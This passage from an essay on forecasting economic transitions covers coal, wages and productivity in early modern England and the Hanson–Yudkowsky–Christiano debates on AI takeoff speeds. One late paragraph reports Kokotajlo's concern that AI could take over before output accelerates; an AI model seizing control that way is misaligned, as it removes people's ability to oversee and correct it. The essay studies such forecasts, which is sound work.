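| 1650 to about 1750 | Under 1% | About 150 years |
| About 1750 to between the world wars | Just under 3% | About 25 years |
| Between the world wars to about 2000 | About 8% | About 9 years |

Before 1750, Price's count of journals doubled five times as fast as the count of cited works. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that total output was then growing by about 0.6% a year, doubling every 116 years. Measured by cited works, science was growing no faster than the economy in this period.

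After 1750 the count of cited works supports Hanson better. It grew by nearly 3% a year, while British output grew by about 0.6% a year until about 1781. This faster growth would have given about 30 years of notice, or 60 in the natural sciences, where Bornmann and Mutz date the change to 1720. However, the count has a serious weakness because modern scientists rarely cite very old work. When Bornmann and Mutz used only publications from 2012, they found much lower growth in the oldest period.

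Later data give a long-run average close to Price's figure. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four publication databases and found overall growth of 4.1% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years. It counted all publications up to each date, though, and a running total keeps rising even when scientists publish less. The best-fitting model has five periods with different growth rates, some of which match industrialisation and the Second World War.

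Science may also have followed the economy. Bornmann and colleagues treat economic growth mainly as a cause of scientific growth, because research needs money and countries grew rich for centuries without modern science. They found that the British economy grew slightly more slowly than British science. But their economic series starts in 1770 and includes inflation, so it can't show which sped up first.

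### Coal and wind

Coal is a better test of the fast-sector method, because estimates exist for both coal and the total it belonged to. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reproduce the historian Tony Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules:

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 140.8 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
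| Wind | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 24.4 |
| Animals, people, firewood and water | 58.0 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 95.7 | 121.8 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Between 1560 and 1700, coal use doubled about every 39 years, while all other energy use took about 257 years to double. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated the growth of total energy use would have forecast about 470 petajoules for 1850. Extrapolating coal and other energy separately gives about 1,350 petajoules, much closer to the actual 1,835. In this case, most of the increase was predictable 150 years ahead from a sector that was already growing fast.

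But the forecast would have looked poor for a long time. Coal's doubling time lengthened to 67 years between 1700 and 1750, and by 1750 coal use was nearly a third below the forecast. An observer could reasonably have concluded that coal was another fast-growing sector reaching its limits.

Wind grew faster than coal as a source of energy throughout the eighteenth century. Between 1750 and 1800 it doubled every 23 years, compared with 33 for coal. Anyone in 1800 who expected the fastest-growing source of energy to become the next major one would have wrongly chosen wind. Its growth then slowed to a doubling every 53 years, and its share of energy use fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. Growth rates alone gave no reason to expect coal to keep growing and wind to slow down.

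### When English growth began

Rising energy use does not by itself show that an economy was becoming more productive. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured economic series for the period. As in Kremer's model, land is fixed, so wages fall as population rises. In their simplest version,

w = φ + a − αl

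where w is the logarithm of real wages, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity and φ is a constant. The number α shows how sharply extra workers reduce wages. Changes in wages that population does not explain count as changes in productivity.

The estimate of α uses the Black Death of 1348, a large fall in population that was not caused by changes in wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70, so a 10% fall in the number of workers raises wages by about 8%.

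Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity grew little in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict.

The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, though the simple model gives only a 60% chance that growth started before 1640 and a 73% chance that it started before 1680. Estimates of how fast productivity grew depend heavily on the model:

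| Model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1810 | Growth per decade, from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Adding capital | 3% | 16% |
| Also letting land become less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. The rates also changed between drafts. In March 2023, they reported 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% afterwards. The start date has been more stable, and they kept 1600 in the version published in 2025.

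If this is right, productivity growth foreshadowed the Industrial Revolution by almost two centuries, but nobody in 1650 could have seen the trend. In the simplest model, temporary swings in productivity were typically about 4%, as large as a decade of growth. Even modern historians with the same archives disagree about how much productivity grew. A series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

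Wages were much easier to observe, but they would have misled people about productivity in two periods. Between 1270 and 1440, so many workers died that real wages rose by 161% without any growth in productivity. Between 1730 and 1800, rapid population growth caused real wages to fall slightly even though productivity grew.

### Breaks in British output

Crafts and Mills instead used annual estimates of output that other historians built from records of farming, industry and services. They fitted straight-line trends to the logarithms of output and allowed the growth rate to change at a few dates. Their figures cover England until 1700, Britain from then until 1870, and the United Kingdom from 1870.

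| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1352 to 1663 | 0.03% |
| | 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% |
| | 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% |
| | 1822 to 1913 | 1.03% |
| Total output | 1476 to 1781 | 0.60% |
| | 1781 to 1913 | 2.04% |
| Industrial output | 1446 to 1781 | 0.67% |
| | 1781 to 1913 | 2.66% |

Output per person also began to grow well before the Industrial Revolution, but not steadily. It grew quickly for 44 years, then more slowly for over a century. The fast growth might have looked like the start of a new age of growth in 1707 and like a temporary spurt by 1770.

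Industrial output directly tests Hanson's idea, and the idea fails. Before 1781, industry as a whole grew barely faster than the economy, and the two sped up in the same year. Any small sector already growing at the new speed was narrower than industry, such as one branch of textiles or metalworking, and an observer would have had to pick the right one.

The dates of the breaks in output per person are uncertain. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from a narrative written by historians who knew what happened later. Another study they mention allowed two breaks and placed them in 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills used their own more flexible method, which lets the trend change gradually, they could not reliably distinguish growth in one period from growth in another. Yearly growth varied too much, with a variance at least 35 times that of the trend.

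### Why earlier growth faded

Other economies had sustained growth before England did. Bouscasse and colleagues list classical Greece and Rome, China under the Song dynasty, and the Dutch and Islamic golden ages as cases in which growth lasted for generations and then stopped. An observer who treated sustained growth as a sign of a transition would have had at least five false alarms.

Their model offers an explanation. Rising productivity raises wages, which makes the population grow faster, and the larger population then pushes wages back down. The two forces balance when

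log of wages = μ / (αγ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. With γ at 0.09 and α at its pre-industrial value of 0.49, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually make wages four times as high as they would be without growth. With α at 0.22, the estimate for 1860, it would make them 19 times as high. The same productivity growth can thus produce a limited golden age or a lasting transformation, depending on how much the economy relies on land.

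This suggests watching land. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that cities and small-scale manufacturing grew between 1600 and 1800, but that land limited their growth until steam power let the economy replace it with coal. Coal takes up little land, whereas draught animals need pasture and firewood needs forest. The essay also suggests that AI could cause explosive growth by replacing labour in a similar way, though labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

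There is good evidence that land became less important. After 1760, population and capital grew very quickly but land rents rose only modestly, which would be strange if land were still as scarce as before. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred model, α, which reflects land's importance in production, roughly halves between 1760 and 1860. Allowing for this lowers estimated productivity growth after 1810 from 16% to 5% a decade, so replacing land accounts for most of what had looked like faster productivity growth.

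The evidence for steam as the trigger is weaker. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites estimates that water supplied 70% of industrial power in 1800 and coal 20%, with coal overtaking water around 1830. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports a similar finding by Nicholas Crafts that steam added little to growth until after 1830, because the industries using it had been a small part of the economy. Total output had by then been growing at the faster rate for about half a century, so steam came too late to explain the acceleration in 1781, though it may explain why growth did not fade.

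Land's importance may have started to fall long before 1760. Bouscasse and colleagues hold it constant until that year because their data on rents and capital start then, so their estimates cannot show an earlier change. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, mostly as heat, which suggests that an earlier change did occur. But land's importance would not have been a useful guide to every transition. The essay points out that farming also raised productivity enormously without making land less important.

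### What predicted where industry appeared

National data offer only one Industrial Revolution to study, so Kelly and colleagues compare 41 English counties to find which conditions predicted the share of men working in textiles in 1831. Low farm wages in the 1760s, a large supply of mechanical skill and access to markets together explain about 70% of the variation. A county with 10% more skilled mechanics had a textile share about 21% higher, and one with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% lower.

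Literacy, the number of booksellers, local banks and distance from coal, all popular explanations for industrialisation, did little to explain which counties industrialised. The spread of printing after 1450, far cheaper books and rising literacy in England still came early enough to be warnings.

Coal did predict the location of metalworking, which used it for heat. It may also have helped textiles indirectly. Counties near coalfields had more skilled mechanics, and Kelly and colleagues argue that centuries of working metal with coal produced the craftsmen who later built spinning machines. Skill and low wages did not predict employment in shoemaking or woodworking as they did in textiles, so the textile result is less likely to just reflect where people worked in general.

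*The Last Crusade* objects that no adequate local statistics on skilled workers exist for the eighteenth century. To measure skill, Kelly and colleagues instead used the 1851 census to count mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over by county of birth. Most of these men would have become apprentices in the 1790s, after output growth had sped up. New textile mills might therefore have created the skills that were supposed to predict them.

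Kelly and colleagues address this with the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Low fees suggest that a county had many skilled masters competing for boys to train. When the researchers used fees to predict skill, and predicted skill to explain textiles, the estimated effect was at least as large as before. The fees could be useful as a warning sign because parents paid them and so knew them at the time. But fees alone explain less than a quarter of the variation in skill between counties.

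A person in 1770 with a list of wages and fees might have guessed that Lancashire and West Yorkshire would overtake Gloucestershire, then the centre of the woollen industry, but only if they knew that low wages were a good sign. The economic historian Robert Allen argues the reverse at the national level, that high English wages made labour-saving machines profitable. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015) finds that the best predictor of industry in France in the 1830s was the quality of the workforce, judged by height.

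County comparisons can explain where industry grew without explaining why it grew in the 1780s rather than a century earlier. They also show regional differences that national averages hide. Between the 1760s and 1830s, money wages rose by 80–90% in industrialising counties but only 15–25% in farming ones. The national average rose by about 50%, as did prices, so average real wages appeared unchanged.

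### Belief in progress

Some historians, including Joel Mokyr, think growth began when people came to believe that science could improve their lives. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* by analysing the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that scientific and religious language began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment, and works about industry did so from the eighteenth century.

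The dates depend on the sample. In a January 2024 draft that used 173,031 works, Almelhem and colleagues dated both the separation of science from religion and the change in industrial works to the seventeenth century. In a larger collection, these changes appeared up to a century later. On the published dates, the language changed well after productivity began to grow, so the change could not have started that growth, though it may have helped to sustain or speed it up. A study of English books also can't show how often such language spread in countries that did not industrialise.

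### What people at the time could have seen

The table compares these measures with 1781, when Crafts and Mills find that total British output sped up.

| Measure | When it changed | Notice before 1781 | Could people have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | About 1600 | About 180 years | No, it takes centuries of wage and population records |
| Output per person | 1663, then slowed in 1707 | About 120 years | No, historians worked it out much later |
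| Coal use | Already growing fast by 1700 | At least 80 years | Partly, from trade and daily life |
| Language of books | Eighteenth century | Up to about 80 years | Only as a general impression |
| Scientific publications | 1720 to 1750 | 30 to 60 years | Yes, but there were few journals |
| Real wages | After 1800 | None | Yes |

The measures that gave the earliest warning of the Industrial Revolution were the hardest to observe at the time. Britain held its first census in 1801, so for most of this period people could not reliably calculate anything per person. Wages were familiar to everyone but gave no warning. The most visible change was the growth of London, from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, doubling about every 48 years. That growth could have misled observers about where the transition would happen, because the new industries grew mainly in the north and the Midlands,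 between Liverpool, Birmingham and Sheffield.

Coal comes closest to a warning that people at the time could have used. Ships carried about half a million tons a year from north-eastern ports to London in the first half of the eighteenth century, so merchants could follow at least part of the trade. But to foresee the transition, they would have had to judge that coal's slowdown after 1700 was temporary and that a fuel used mainly for heat would eventually drive machines.

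## Arguments about how to choose a metric in advance

A London merchant in 1750 could count coal ships, but he needed a reason from outside that data to track coal rather than wind, wages or printed books. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online for weeks about where such reasons should come from. They were debating AI, but much of the debate was about earlier transitions and what an observer at the time could have known.

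### Testing ideas on familiar cases

Hanson argues that whether farming resembles industry, or AI resembles either, depends on what the comparison is for. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, one needs its length, head weight and recoil but not its colour, while someone judging it as a wall decoration needs the colour and can ignore the recoil. He calls each such selection of features an abstraction. For predicting growth, he prefers the abstractions of economists who study growth and innovation, because thousands of researchers have tried them on many cases over decades.

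Hanson's rule for unfamiliar problems is to test ideas "near", where data are plentiful, before applying them "far". Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to settle any doubts by testing the markets on short-term questions, where results arrive quickly and other forecasts exist for comparison. New theories are easy to invent, and one distant case can't show which are good. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is still that they use untested abstractions.

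Some tools help people improve other tools, and a set of tools that improve one another quickly might transform the economy. Hanson thinks at most three such bursts of improvement in human history have had a lasting effect on world growth. He gives the example of the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers suited this kind of mutual improvement, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Anyone who believed self-improving tools cause transitions would have watched his laboratory, but it was a false alarm. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

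The rule helps little with the oldest transitions. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it appeared. Hanson answered that some imaginary observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". This concession covers two of the four transitions on his list. An observer in 1700, by contrast, could have learned from several thousand years of farming societies.

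Hanson was also less confident in his own series than its precise doubling times suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it didn't continue, he put the chance of that at between 1/4 and 1/2, or "one or two bits of surprise". (An event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of surprise, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and 1/4 gives two.)

### Trends and what produces them

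Yudkowsky's main objection is that a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades by 2008, and he accepted extending it to 2015. He objected when Kurzweil extended it past the arrival of machines much smarter than people, because the trend had been produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his example of minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours. It would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

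The same objection applies to Hanson's list. Natural selection enlarged animal brains by changing genes, whereas human populations later grew largely because people passed on ideas. A trend in the first process needn't predict anything about the second, and the fossil trend in the largest brains did not foreshadow humans at all.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is the first replicator. Before it existed, how common a thing was depended only on how likely it was to form and how long it lasted. Suppose a replicating molecule had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming in a given place, and then made 10¹⁰ copies of itself. The probability of finding it in a randomly chosen place would rise to about 10⁻²⁰. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those copied themselves better, which began a search for better designs. Nothing in the earlier history of stars and planets showed this happening on a smaller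 scale.

Even an observer who noticed the replicator could easily have measured the wrong thing, such as the total mass of life. A single mountain outweighed all early life. Replacing several tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have reduced that mass but advanced evolution by billions of years. Hanson said he had no important disagreements with this account.

In the dialogue "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen intelligence, and who argue about the first humans. The Skeptic extrapolates from the record, noting that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything complicated, and that a stone handaxe is far simpler than a dividing cell. The Believer reasons from how brains work. Because a brain can learn about designs it hasn't tried, the Believer expects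 it to search perhaps a thousand times as fast as natural selection. The Believer's boldest forecast is that brains will be able, in a billion years, to design a thousand-part machine in only ten years.

The Believer identifies the right cause but still gets the numbers very wrong. Yudkowsky accepts this limit on his own method, which he thinks can support the prediction that "things should speed up here" but not a new doubling time. The dialogue is less useful as evidence that causal reasoning works, because he wrote both parts knowing which speaker was right. A Believer equally enthusiastic about whale or parrot brains could have given much the same speech.

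### Several explanations for the same history

Yudkowsky also doubts that testing ideas on past data settles as much as Hanson thinks, because several explanations usually fit. Moore's Law could describe how computing power grows with time, with investment in chip factories, or with the amount of thinking researchers do. All three fit the historical data because time, money and research effort rose together. The explanations give different forecasts only when these stop rising together, as would happen if researchers suddenly thought much faster.

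Another of his examples comes from the growth economics that Hanson recommends. One influential model assumes that new ideas come from combining old ones. With N ideas taken three at a time, the number of combinations is

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

Ten ideas give 120 combinations of three and a hundred give 161,700, so ideas soon outnumber the people available to explore them. The model then depends only on this shortage of people. Any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the data equally well, so the fit is not evidence that ideas come from combinations of three.

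Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own abstractions had the same problem and had not been tested. Yudkowsky countered that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers also rested on new assumptions, and left out the possibility of machines thinking faster than people. Both criticisms seem fair. A theory that has worked well on ordinary economies deserves some trust, but it deserves much less once someone modifies it to cover a new case.

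Yudkowsky's preferred metric is how quickly a process finds better designs, but nobody can measure it. Hanson tried to derive predictions from the idea. If the biggest accelerations come from changes to the process of innovation itself, they should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson compared these predictions with five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two matched the second group and none matched the first. He also thought it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

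Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that might use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. It would replace the old kind, but the same prey would then support fewer wolves, so population would fall as design improved. He admitted that farming hadn't occurred to him as a major innovation. He values it mainly because it led to trade, debt records, writing and specialised professions. Hanson hoped that if these ideas couldn't be connected to the historical record, they could be connected to some other data. His point matters more for choosing a metric, because a quantity closer to the cause should be more informative, but only if someone can measure it.

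### A cause that did supply a metric

Physics offers a case where knowledge of the cause produced a usable measure. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The important number is k, the average number of new splits that each split causes. If S neutrons enter from outside in each round and k is below 1, the total settles at

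S × (1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k)

| k | Level at which the neutron count settles |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × S |
| 0.99 | 100 × S |
| 0.999 | 1,000 × S |
| 1 or more | It keeps rising |

As Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. Someone watching only the count could have concluded that it would always level off. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and before the last pull he announced that this time the count would keep climbing. The count then doubled every two minutes, with k at 1.0006.

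Anyone who knew the formula could find a warning in the count. One divided by the count is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls in a straight line towards zero as k approaches 1. The theory showed that k was the number that mattered and how to infer it from the count that the instruments recorded.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses Fermi's nuclear pile to introduce the question of whether gains in intelligence can produce further gains, though he stresses that he doesn't mean it as an analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence or economic growth, so historical transitions are much harder to predict, but the example shows what a good metric would have to do.

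### Watching what is being optimised

Paul Christiano proposed a more practical rule in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post about how quickly AI might go from modest to overwhelming effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" but can change very quickly on other metrics. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more surviving offspring, not those that were good at science or technology. There could therefore have been a few simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology but that selection had not already made.

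The essay compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the company finally creates one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had tried to increase its sales from the start would not have had that jump. Christiano expects AI to progress more smoothly than human evolution did because developers are trying to make it useful.

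The rule for choosing a metric is to identify what is being rewarded, watch that, and expect surprises elsewhere. Humans are a difficult case for this rule because their numbers and range eventually grew enormously, which looks like a jump in the very thing selection rewards. Christiano replies that selection acts on present benefits to individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, while most of the benefits go to the group and to later generations. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because an observer has to know exactly whose success is being rewarded and over what period. In 1700, nobody was trying to increase world product. Merchants wanted profits and households wanted cheap heat, so an observer following the rule would have watched prices and costs in particular trades.

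Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. In his view, they lack generality. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting rivals happened to produce brains that could, much later, build nuclear power stations. Something similar could happen with AI even if developers aim for usefulness, because what they can build depends on both what they want and which designs work.

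He also predicted that, however abrupt a change was, someone would be able to look back and find a smooth precursor. For example, an hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical. This is a good argument against judging metrics in hindsight, but it also applies to his side, since an abrupt change is just as easy to find afterwards by choosing a metric with a threshold.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* questions whether optimising a quantity makes it change smoothly. It describes possible designs as points on a landscape, with better designs higher up, and evolution as moving across it in small steps, mostly uphill. A process that always takes the steepest route is more likely to meet a cliff than one that wanders at random, so the optimised quantity might jump more often than others. The essay adds that AI researchers optimise narrower stand-ins for intelligence rather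 than intelligence itself, much as natural selection did.

One reader replied that selection may not have favoured general intelligence until late in human evolution, and that progress could have been continuous, though fast, from then on. If so, the human case is weak evidence about AI in either direction, and an observer would have had to notice a change in what selection favoured before there was any trend to follow.

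### Whether culture made the difference

Since the human brain is mostly an enlarged ape brain, the decisive change may have been in how people learned from one another. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that without culture, everything the animals of one generation learn is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in their genes survives. A species that starts to pass on even a small part of what it learns gains a second, much faster way to accumulate improvements. On this view, an observer should have tracked how much knowledge survived from one generation to the next.

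*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, considers why other animals didn't reach human-level intelligence before humans did. Each explanation suggests a different metric.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's rough probability | What an observer could have watched |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until other skills are good enough | 40% | How accurately animals copy one another |
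| Culture would be useful, but selection on individuals favours it only weakly | 45% | Whether groups reward teaching and punish deception |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities | 15% | Memory, planning and reasoning |

The last column is an inference from Ngo's explanations. Two of them imply that culture could appear abruptly even if selection had favoured it all along, and Ngo gives those two a combined 55%. The remaining explanation is closest to Christiano's. Ngo calls the numbers very rough, and they don't settle the matter.

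The case for a threshold rests partly on arithmetic. If each learner copies a skill successfully with probability p, the skill passes along a chain of 1 / (1 − p) people on average, the same sum as for the uranium pile. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles this length. The effect is also large for techniques that combine several skills, such as building a house.

| Chance of copying one skill | Average length of the chain | Chance of copying ten skills in a row |
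|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 people | 35% |
| 95% | 20 people | 60% |
| 99% | 100 people | 90% |

So a modest improvement in copying could have had large effects without a visible change in brain size. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to teach than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house, in which case the number of shared skills would rise gradually even if each one appeared suddenly. Ngo accepted the point but thought accurate copying would matter more when later skills build on earlier ones.

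Handaxes changed little for a very long time, which is a problem for copying accuracy as a metric. Toolmakers must have either copied the design very faithfully or kept reinventing it. If they copied it, they passed it down through long chains of copying without improving it much. Accurate copying may be necessary for culture to accumulate, but it can't be sufficient, because somebody also has to add something worth copying.

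Ngo's essay led to an exchange about what the human case implies. Christiano's argument requires that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and that AI developers are good at finding the equivalent changes in their own systems. Ngo gave these claims probabilities of 50% and 30%. A commenter multiplied them to get a 15% chance that the argument works, and asked why Ngo had only slightly changed his mind. Ngo replied that by this stage of the debate he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

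Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, then said he had read the first claim the opposite way. If simple changes could transform chimpanzees, he reasoned, they might also transform AI, which would favour a sudden jump. A fact is a weak basis for choosing a metric when careful readers disagree about which conclusion it supports.

Shah and Ngo did find a clearer question, which was how smoothly monkeys would progress if someone bred them for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a similar jump, but no one can run the experiment. Ngo also suspected that no one would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

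### Returns on bigger brains

Yudkowsky explains the human leap as a series of improvements that made one another more valuable. Understanding other individuals might have helped our ancestors understand themselves, which might have led to language, then politics, and then stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He admits that fossils can't show the order of these changes, and that it is very hard to predict which changes will set off such a series.

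Yudkowsky is more confident that intelligence didn't become steadily harder to improve. He argues that if each gain had required far more selection than the last, later steps should have taken far longer, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In 2008 he made the related point that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, even though humans are enormously more capable.

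Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of time intervals "incredibly oversimplified", because selection can be stronger in one period than another. Also, if much of the human advantage came from accumulated culture, comparing brain size with human achievements makes bigger brains look more productive than they were. An observer who used that comparison to forecast the effect of the next increase in brain size would have overestimated it.

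### Where to draw the boundary

People in these debates can often get the answer they want by choosing the comparison. They can argue that AI progress will be slow because it is like the Industrial Revolution, or fast because it is like the step from chimpanzees to humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis" and suggests that one could just as well argue that progress will be slow because AI's metal case makes it like a turtle.

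The choice of field similarly affects how smooth a trend looks. Christiano expects big jumps mainly in fields where few people work, because in a crowded field somebody makes each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible. A critic objected that whether a field is crowded depends on how one defines it. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the theory can say that the relevant field was the small one.

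Suppose a field has 100 parts, each with a performance of 1. In one year, 99 of them improve by 2% and the other improves a hundredfold. The ordinary average roughly doubles. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, rises by only 7%. Someone who tracked only the unusual part would report a hundredfold increase. All three measurements are correct, and the best one depends on what that part can do. The atomic bomb may have been a small advance in military technology averaged over all its branches, but that average would have obscured progress in the branch that mattered most.

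Christiano's reply suggests plotting a new technology against the one it will replace and estimating when the lines will cross, which is more useful than a single average. This is possible because a new technology usually starts out worse, and in important fields people notice it and invest before it catches up. The method works only if the new technology is already visible and people have agreed on what to compare. In 1700, coal was visible as a source of heat, but nobody could yet compare it with water as a source of power for cotton mills.

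Christiano forecasts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. This forecast avoids the boundary problem by using the broadest total available. He chose the factor of four because he believed no past acceleration had been that abrupt. The research group AI Impacts then checked a historical series and found two exceptions around the time of the farming transition, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the historical record, though he suspected that better data would make the jumps look less abrupt.

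In Hanson's CES model, too, no 6,000-year doubling of world product came before the first 1,500-year doubling. With the model's fitted parameters, the 1,500-year doubling began in about 5300 BC, and output had grown by only about 18% in the 6,000 years before that. If the population figures are right, someone who waited for a slower doubling as a warning of farming would have waited too long. Yudkowsky expects this method to fail for AI too, because he thinks world output could stay close to its trend until AI abruptly ends that trend.

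### A procedure for choosing

These arguments suggest a procedure that would at least make it harder to pick a winner in hindsight:

1. Name a cause that could produce faster growth, and explain how it would do so.
2. Choose the measurable quantity nearest to that cause.
3. Before looking at the data, write down the metric, the boundary of the field and the change that would count as a warning.
4. Backtest the rule on a past transition.
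5. Apply the same rule to other places and periods, and count the false alarms.

For the Industrial Revolution, the proposed cause is that coal freed the economy from its dependence on land. The nearest measure is coal's share of energy use, and the warning sign might be this share passing one half. This happened in England and Wales around 1700, some 80 years before total output sped up. Wind would not have met this rule, because it supplied very little energy even though it grew faster. To count false alarms, a historian would need similar figures for other economies, including some whose growth faded. But the choice of coal and one half still benefits from hindsight, and writing the rule down first fully prevents that only for transitions that haven't happened yet.

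Hanson would probably object to the first step if the cause came from a new theory. His own forecasts mostly leave out causes, and he extends the series without knowing which innovation will come next. He would not object to backtests or to counting false alarms, since both test an idea where data exist.

Yudkowsky would insist on naming a cause but would give much less weight to the last two steps, because a rule's record on coal or farming may be irrelevant if the next transition comes from something new. Instead, he proposes that each side write down how much improvement it expects from a given investment in intelligence, and say which versions of its theory history has already ruled out. However, he has no track record to support his preference for causes over trends. In 2008 he couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods had conflicted and one had proved better.

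Christiano would change the second step and choose the quantity that people are working hardest to improve, even if another is closer to the cause. He would also exclude most of biological evolution when counting false alarms because, in his view, natural selection wasn't directed at technology. None of the three has an obvious reason to reject the third step, which is also the best answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that somebody can always find a smooth precursor afterwards.

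## Measures of AI progress and of its economic effects

Unlike anyone before farming or industry, people who follow AI suspect that a transition might be coming, so they can choose a metric and a warning sign before they know the result. But the candidate metrics give conflicting signals. Progress in measured AI capability has sped up at least once since 2024, while world output is still growing at around 3% a year.

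### Output as a warning

Many forecasters define the transition itself by economic output. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to using output this way. He argues that people want a warning while they can still change what happens, and he thinks AI could take over before output accelerates.

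Output could lag behind AI capabilities in several ways. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so that very capable systems exist without making everybody rich. Output also counts goods at their prices, which can fall faster than use rises. Suppose a town buys 1,000 pages of translation a year at $20 a page, and AI then cuts the price to one cent. If the town now translates a million pages a year, its spending falls from $20,000 to $10,000 while its use of translation rises a thousandfold. Statisticians try to correct for such price falls, but this is hardest when a product is new.

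In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric*, a reader replied that growth was already picking up by 1700. The reader cited world population rather than output. Population growth rose from 0.18% a year before 1700 to 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better metric than world product, because output should accelerate in those countries first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

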